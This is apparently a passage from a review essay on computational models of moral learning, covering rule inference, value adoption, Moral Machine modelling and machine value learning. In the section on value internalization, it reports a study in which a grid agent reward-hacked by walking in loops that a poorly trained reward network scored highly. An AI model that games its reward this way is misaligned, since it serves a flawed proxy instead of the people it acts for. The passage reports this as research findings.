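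A learner whose model lacks those inequality terms can mispredict people who care about inequality. Suppose a woman gives her own payoff a weight of 0.9 and a stranger's a weight of 0.1. She also loses 0.3 for each unit she is ahead and 0.1 for each unit she is behind. While she is ahead, a unit for the stranger is worth 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 to her and a unit of her own is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so her WTR is 0.67. While she is behind, the two values are 0 and 1, so her WTR is 0. A learner using the 2017 formula has to describe her with a single number. If he has mostly seen her deal with people poorer than herself, he will expect her to be generous to richer people too. Seeing her in both situations wouldn't help him much, because he would grow more certain of an average that fits neither.

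This worry is realistic. Stanley and his co-authors found that aversion to being ahead was stronger than aversion to being behind, but their participants expected other people to be more averse to being behind. So real learners, unlike the simulated learner, apparently start with a partly wrong theory of how others choose.

### Learning rules from a few violations

The appendix to the 2017 model subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule, but it doesn't explain how a learner learns the rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), offer a Bayesian account based on the "size principle", which says that when two hypotheses fit the evidence and one is nested inside the other, the narrower one is more probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains this with dice. A friend picks a die at random from several with between six and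 ten sides, rolls it twelve times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

A rule against causing some harm is likewise narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it. If every violation a child hears about is something a person did, she should conclude that the rule covers only acts. The experiments showed participants example violations of a rule and then asked about new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants counted a failure to prevent the harm as a violation when their examples included omissions, but not when they had seen only harmful acts.

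Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example was enough to produce the narrow reading. The size principle seems too weak to explain this on its own. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, a single violation favours the narrow rule by only two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have already learned from many earlier rules that rules usually concern acts. This would be the same higher-level learning as in the marbles example.

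*Learning social rules* objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary, and that people can ask what purpose a rule serves. For example, someone might learn that only men may vote, then notice that no sensible purpose for voting rights justifies excluding women. A learner who only infers the existing rule could never improve on it.

The size principle also applies to which people a rule binds. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed violations of a new rule to 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. All the violators belonged to one of two unfamiliar groups. Participants then judged whether the rule applied only to that group or to the other as well. If the groups are the same size and violators are a random sample of everyone the rule binds, four violations in a row by members of one group are 2⁴ = 16 times as probable under a rule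 for that group alone as under a rule for both. A child who never sees the other group gets no such evidence, because she would see the same violations under either rule.

Adults and children aged seven and eight responded to the statistical evidence roughly as they should. Children aged five and six mostly judged that the rule applied to everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. These results count against the view that merely noticing two groups makes people assume separate rules for each. They are less informative about parochial values in the 2017 sense, because whom a rule binds is a different question from whose welfare counts. For example, a person may think that stealing is wrong for everyone and still care far more when the victim is her cousin.

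### Taking on other people's concerns

Magid and Schulz (2017), in *Moral alchemy*, studied how something trivial can become morally important because a loved one cares about it. Their example is Pogs, the collectible cardboard discs of the 1990s. Snapping a Pog in half isn't normally wrong, but a parent who did it in front of a child who adored Pogs would seem cruel. Magid and Schulz insist on the difference between respecting a value and adopting it, since the parent can respect the child's love of Pogs without coming to share it.

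The 2017 utility function gives the same result without changing a person's weights. Suppose neglecting homework breaks a rule that matters to a father and carries a penalty of 10 units. His daughter doesn't care about marks, but her γ is 0.5 and her weight on him is 0.8. Neglecting her homework then lowers her utility by 0.5×0.8×10 = 4 units. Moral alchemy is therefore closer to recursive utility than to external alignment.

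In Magid and Schulz's first experiment, 214 online participants rated how strongly they endorsed statements from 21 categories, ranging from dress to harm. They then rated how strongly another person, either someone they loved (108 participants) or an acquaintance (106), would endorse different statements from the same categories. Finally, they judged how wrong most people would think it was to neglect a third set of behaviours. In categories that the other person seemed to care about more than the participant did, the average judgment of wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100 was 61.0 in the loved-one group and 57.4 in the acquaintance group. In the remaining categories the gap was 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

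The second experiment had 131 participants in the loved-one condition and 134 in the acquaintance condition. It replaced the question about wrongness with a scale from convention to personal value to moral matter. When the other person cared more, the average was 48.1 in the loved-one condition and 45.6 in the acquaintance condition. Otherwise, the averages were almost identical. In both experiments the loved-one average was higher in 16 of the 21 categories.

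The differences are small, as Magid and Schulz acknowledge, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The main test in the first experiment treated 2,101 ratings from 214 people as independent, which overstates the certainty. In the second, the effect was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069) once the analysis controlled for participants' earlier ratings. The final question in each experiment was also about what most people would think, so someone could score highly on it without changing her own values.

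Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, address adoption more directly. They told people how others had judged moral dilemmas and compared two explanations of how this information influenced them. Under "decision biasing", other people's views affect a person's choice in the moment but not her values, as when she donates only while her colleagues are watching. Under "value shaping", they change the values behind her later choices, so that she keeps donating even after changing jobs. The value-shaping model better explained why the changes in people's choices persisted, and the decision-biasing model did not fit adequately.

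External alignment needs something like value shaping, because the learner has to apply the copied weights in new situations. But the 2017 formula also makes each person's influence depend on how much the learner values that person. Calcott and Cushman's comparison is about how social information affects a person, and it doesn't show whether people learn more from those they love.

The averaging formula also gives good and bad examples equal weight, but people may not. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues had participants play a cheating game in honest and dishonest social settings. Participants cheated more in the dishonest setting, but the honest setting did not change how much they cheated. Averaging would also predict this if participants were already about as honest as the honest group. If they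 weren't, the formula is missing an asymmetry between good and bad examples, and moral exemplars would have less influence than they do in the simulations.

### Learning from how decisions turn out

People can also change how they make moral decisions when there is nobody to copy. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports the experiments behind Lieder's talk. There were four, with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. An everyday example is whether to tell a friend the truth about his bad cooking or lie to spare his feelings. After each choice, participants read what happened.

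For a random half of the participants, following the rule always turned out well and cost–benefit reasoning always turned out badly. For the other half, it was the reverse. In the first experiment, when cost–benefit reasoning led to good results, the share of participants choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. When following the rule led to good results, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Participants shifted toward the approach that worked, but many still chose the other on the last dilemma, even though the feedback was perfectly consistent.

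The researchers also examined what participants were learning. The successful option sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant refraining, so participants could not succeed consistently just by learning to act. Computational models showed that many were learning which decision-making strategy to trust. This learning carried over to donation decisions with real stakes. In the fourth experiment, it also carried over to a separate study that participants believed other researchers were running, which makes it unlikely that they were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

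This is better evidence of a lasting change than the experiments on moral alchemy provide, and the 2017 model has no mechanism for it. People could both copy values and learn them from outcomes, since someone may copy her parents' values and later revise them through experience. The experiments did not test whether good experiences with strangers lead people to give strangers more weight, as they do in the simulations by Spiteri and colleagues.

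### Can an attachment change someone's principles?

None of these experiments tests internal alignment directly. To do so, researchers could get participants to grow fond of one member of an unfamiliar group, then measure how they divide benefits among the other members. The researchers would have to hide that member's values, because participants who copied an impartial member's values would change how they divide benefits in the same way.

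Changing attitudes towards gay people in the United States show how hard it is to distinguish internal alignment from copying other people's values. May notes that opinion shifted across age groups, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so the replacement of older generations can explain only a small part of the change. He thinks a larger part came from people whose child or friend came out, and who resolved the conflict between their love for that person and their attitude towards gay people by accepting gay people in general. Internal alignment predicts this pattern, but a gay daughter probably holds inclusive views herself, so her parents may also have copied her views.

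Most participants in these studies were adults with long-established values, while the 2017 model is mainly about how children form theirs. A shift of a few points after a short online survey is weak evidence of how years spent with a caregiver affect a child's values. The studies with children by Partington and colleagues are about the scope of rules, and they included no one younger than five.

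People can also infer someone's values without adopting them. In a study by Quillien and colleagues, participants recognised which partners cared little about them and responded with anger, but they had no particular reason to become more selfish themselves. An experimenter could test whether inference leads to adoption by measuring how much real money participants give to strangers before and after they observe someone they care about.

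## Moral Machine data and machines that learn values

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end their 2017 paper by suggesting that machines could learn people's moral values the way the simulated child does. A machine that acts with people, or on their behalf, needs to understand those values. Its designers would give it a broad set of moral principles, and it would learn how to weight them through meta-values that depend partly on the people it observes or deals with.

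The designers would have to choose how much structure to build in. With too little, the machine would learn separately how much each person values every other, so it would learn slowly and have to start again with each new person. More structure would speed up learning, but too much might leave the machine unable to represent what people care about. A machine with only the six principles of the 2017 model, for example, could never learn from observation that people care about equality. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present their model as just one point between these extremes.

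"Learning a commonsense moral theory" also suggests that a machine could ask about ambiguous cases, but it doesn't work out how the machine would choose its questions. The earlier example of the parochial and impartial adults shows that the choice matters. If the machine thinks the two kinds of adult are equally likely, it needs one bit of information to settle which kind it is dealing with. Asking whether the adult would give up 4 units to give her brother 12 yields nothing, because both kinds would give the same answer. Asking the same question about a stranger yields 0.22 bits on average, and asking whether she would give 10 units to her brother or 20 to the stranger yields 0.46.

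According to the 2017 paper, the proposal fits well with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person achieve goals that only she knows by inferring them from what she does. But external alignment works only for a learner who already values someone. A child starts out attached to her caregiver, but a machine has no caregiver, so its designers would have to decide whose values count and by how much.

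### Whom should the car spare?

A year later, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) became the first paper to apply the model. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including pregnant women, executives, criminals and dogs.

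The model describes the characters by 18 features, such as young, female, doctor and crossing on a red light. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's value is the sum of the weights for everyone it spares. She chooses between the two outcomes by the same rule as in the 2017 model, with β = 1. Suppose she gives youth a weight of 0.5 and being a doctor a weight of 0.4, and gives no weight to swerving itself. If swerving saves a boy and staying saves a male doctor, swerving is worth 0.1 more, and she chooses to swerve with probability 0.52.

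As in the 2017 model, individuals' weights vary around a group norm. The 2017 simulations fixed in advance how much people differ on each feature and which weights are correlated, but here the learner estimates both. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, evidence about one weight helps the learner estimate the other.

Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, each of whom had answered 13 dilemmas. The models learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five.

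| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Learns from other people's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Each character | One set for everyone | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set for each person | No |
| Full model | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, around a group norm | Yes |

The gap between the first two benchmarks measures the benefit of abstraction, such as learning about "old" instead of old men and old women separately. The gap between Benchmark 3 and the full model measures the benefit of pooling other people's answers, which the learner needs because eight either-or answers can't determine 18 weights. The gap between Benchmark 2 and the full model is meant to measure the benefit of treating people as individuals, although the full model also gains from the learned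 correlations between weights.

The full model and the first two benchmarks became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. Benchmark 3 could not improve because it treats each person in isolation. Kim and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers in the text.

They also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. They measured the model's certainty about each choice by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5, which was only 0.02 for the boy and the doctor. People answered faster when the model was more certain. The model wasn't trained on response times, so this is separate evidence that it captures what makes a dilemma hard. But any model that predicted choices well would probably show the same pattern.

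The study tests much less of the 2017 model than the shared vocabulary suggests. Its features describe the characters and not their relationship to the respondent. Respondents never choose between a relative and a stranger or give up anything themselves, so the model needs no recursive utility and no weights on self, kin or reciprocity. It also drops the attachment term, as Sivill points out in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (2019). Since the learner only predicts other people's answers, it has no values of its own to align. The study therefore tests only abstraction and pooling, and its test of pooling is limited. Each sample came from the whole website and counted as one group, so the study could not show whether knowing someone's country or culture helps predict their answers.

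### Testing how much structure to build in

Sivill rebuilt the model with data from a German study in which 201 people drove a virtual car towards unavoidable obstacles. Some choices put the driver at risk, so this version had a weight for self-preservation, which brings it a little closer to the 2017 model. It predicted 82% of choices. Accuracy reached 85.5% when Sivill combined the group norm with each participant's answers to general questions, such as whether people should protect themselves before others. However, this accuracy varied a lot between test samples. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had suggested using general statements of this kind. For example, a learner who hears "Family comes first!" could conclude that the speaker's weight on kin is higher than her other weights.

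Sivill then tried the method on a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven, then fell, and with eleven features the calculation failed to converge. Choosing the features was also much harder than for the car dilemmas. The 2017 proposal assumes that designers can supply a good set of principles, and Sivill's results suggest that this may be difficult outside a narrow setting.

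With enough data, researchers can use a flexible model to find principles that simpler models lack. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared simple models with a neural network on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans and one for animals | 63.0% |
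| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six features for the type of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network overtook the simple models only after about 100,000 decisions. Its advantage came from cases such as the choice between a pregnant woman crossing illegally and a cat crossing legally. The model with penalties predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. The model subtracted a penalty for breaking the law, but people apparently gave the law little weight when choosing between a human and an animal. Adding features for these types of dilemma closed most of the gap. None of these models used information about the person answering, so 77% accuracy is probably close to the limit for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

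Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared a neural network with the hierarchical Bayesian model. They simulated respondents whose choices followed Kim and colleagues' equations, with average weights based roughly on a Danish sample. When the weights followed a skewed distribution instead of a bell curve, the network predicted choices better than the Bayesian model, even though the researchers had given the Bayesian model the correct average and covariance.

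The network had learned from 2,000 simulated people, about 16 times as many as in Kim and colleagues' largest sample. It learned nothing useful about individuals, since further training on a person's own eight answers made no significant difference. Because every simulated person added up weights in the same way, the comparison tests only the assumption of a bell curve, not whether real people's values are weighted sums.

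### Keeping values after the caregiver leaves

A machine that can predict people's judgments still needs a reason to act on them. In reinforcement learning, that reason is a reward, and a reward that comes from a person stops when the person leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this problem in *Value Internalization* with an agent on a small grid. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After the caregiver left, only the penalty remained, and an ordinary learning agent soon stopped reaching the square.

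Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore gave the agent a second network, which learned from past rewards to predict what the caregiver would have given. The agent's utility became

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1−P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With the predicted reward in place of the caregiver's, the agent kept reaching the square with no measurable loss. After training with one obstacle, it also learned on its own to get round five, and did about as well as an agent that the caregiver was still rewarding. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the square, which required moving a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

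But when the second network had only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while it reached the square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the flawed network scored highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and here the cause was too little feedback rather than a caregiver with bad values.

This agent takes on a caregiver's values, as a child does through external alignment, but it uses no moral principles and does not infer why the caregiver approves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a structured model like the one from 2017 might need less feedback but be less flexible. They liken their agent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers tune the language model to produce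 outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Approval can also be ambiguous. If the caregiver rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, the agent might learn to value moving boulders for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that machines should therefore learn how people's values depend on one another. A woman who gets a flu vaccine probably values it because she wants to avoid flu. A machine that had learned this connection could predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding flu. It could also infer, without seeing her run from a scorpion, that she doesn't want one in her bedroom. The 2017 model doesn't reason this way because it takes each person's welfare as given.

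### Values of groups and of language models

Recent systems share parts of the 2017 model's structure. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used nine choices between train routes from each of 388 Swiss travellers. Its program learned to score routes for speed, cost and comfort, and gave these values positive weights that sum to one. It also grouped the travellers by their choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had suggested that a learner could infer groups from people's values, but they gave their simulated learner the groups in advance.

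A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7% of their choices, and three sets, one for each group, matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers mainly wanted comfort, 88 wanted speed and 38 wanted low cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the speed group as in the whole sample, although the program had no information about why people were travelling. The method is simpler than the 2017 model because everyone in a group has the same weights and nobody's choice affects anyone else's welfare.

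With a single set of weights, almost all the weight fell on comfort. The researchers suspect this happened because, in 28% of comparisons, they had let the program set which route counted as more comfortable. The comfort weight could then reflect other reasons for choosing a route, so a weight's name may not describe what it measures.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, inferred how language models, rather than people, weigh competing values. They asked language models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They then used a Bayesian model of polite speech to estimate how much weight each language model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two. Like the 2017 model, it infers weights on competing utilities from noisy choices. Instructions to be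 kind or informative changed the language models' weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than they changed people's.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked smaller models through training on human or synthetic preferences. The models changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. In the 2017 proposal, designers supply the principles and the machine learns the weights from observation. A language model already has something like these weights from its training text, and later feedback may only adjust them.

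### Learning people's biases

A machine that learns people's values will also learn their prejudices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call moral learning a "double edged sword" because a learner who can pick up principles quickly from sparse data may pick up group biases the same way. A machine built on their model might have more trouble escaping these biases than a child would, because internal alignment depends on attachments to particular outsiders, which a machine would lack unless its designers supplied them.

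In the Moral Machine data, people strongly prefer saving humans to saving animals, but this preference weakens or disappears when all the humans are criminals. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) calls this "criminal dehumanization" and confirms it in a separate experiment. Adding this effect to a model should improve its predictions of people's choices, but a car that acted on those predictions would be less likely to save criminals.

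A disturbing choice in the data can be noise or a mistake rather than prejudice. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 respondents appear to have chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues think this is probably noise, since both their simple model and their neural network predicted the opposite. Kim and colleagues say that a machine needs to distinguish mistakes from socially inappropriate values, and suggest that a slow, wrong choice is more likely to be a mistake. But the machine would first need another way to identify wrong choices, since response times don't show which choices are wrong.

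The best reply to the objection is that explicit weights let people see a bias and remove it. Sivill proposes barring machines from using protected attributes, such as race or age, and cites a test called counterfactual fairness, which a decision passes if it would have been the same for a person from a different demographic group. Suppose a model learns a weight of −0.5 on being homeless and 0.3 on being an executive. It predicts that people will save an executive over a homeless man with probability 0.69. A machine needs both weights to predict people's choices, but if it makes the choice itself, its designers could set both to zero, which would make the probability of saving the executive 0.5.

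They should learn these weights first and then set them to zero. If they left the features out, the model could attribute part of their effect to other features, as happens when a utility function lacks a term for some motive. A neural network has no single weight for each feature that they could set to zero. In the first study by Agrawal and colleagues, the best model with readable weights was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the network.

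Data about what people value can't show which of their weights are biases, so someone still has to decide. Sivill's participants gave children more weight than old people, which could be unfair discrimination or a reasonable concern for those with most of their lives ahead of them. The same problem arises for the weight on kin, because societies disagree about nepotism.

### Predicting values and acting on them

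Even when a person isn't prejudiced, knowing accurately what he wants may not be enough to decide how a machine should treat him. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is nearly harmless. A machine should use his actual values to predict what he will buy, but it might help him more by using the values he would have if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open. Using these informed values could also remove prejudices that rest on false beliefs, but not the prejudice of someone who knows the facts and simply cares less about outsiders.

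There is also a technical difference, because a model used for prediction has to be right only about the options people actually face, while a machine that acts on the model searches for the option that scores highest and may find one that scores highly only because the model is wrong. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 firefighters who differed in how they weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. An algorithm that learned from a fixed set of comparisons matched 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences in new comparisons. But agents trained to act on what it had learned scored zero on a measure of how well their behaviour served the two values, while agents trained on the true values scored 40.5.

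A second algorithm kept asking the simulated firefighters to compare new behaviour as it learned. It matched 96.8% of their preferences, and its agents scored 39.0. This supports the 2017 suggestion that a machine should ask questions, although real people would answer less consistently.

People also change their minds, as some of Maier and colleagues' participants did after only 13 dilemmas with feedback. A machine that had learned their weights beforehand and then stopped updating them would have kept acting on values that some participants no longer held.
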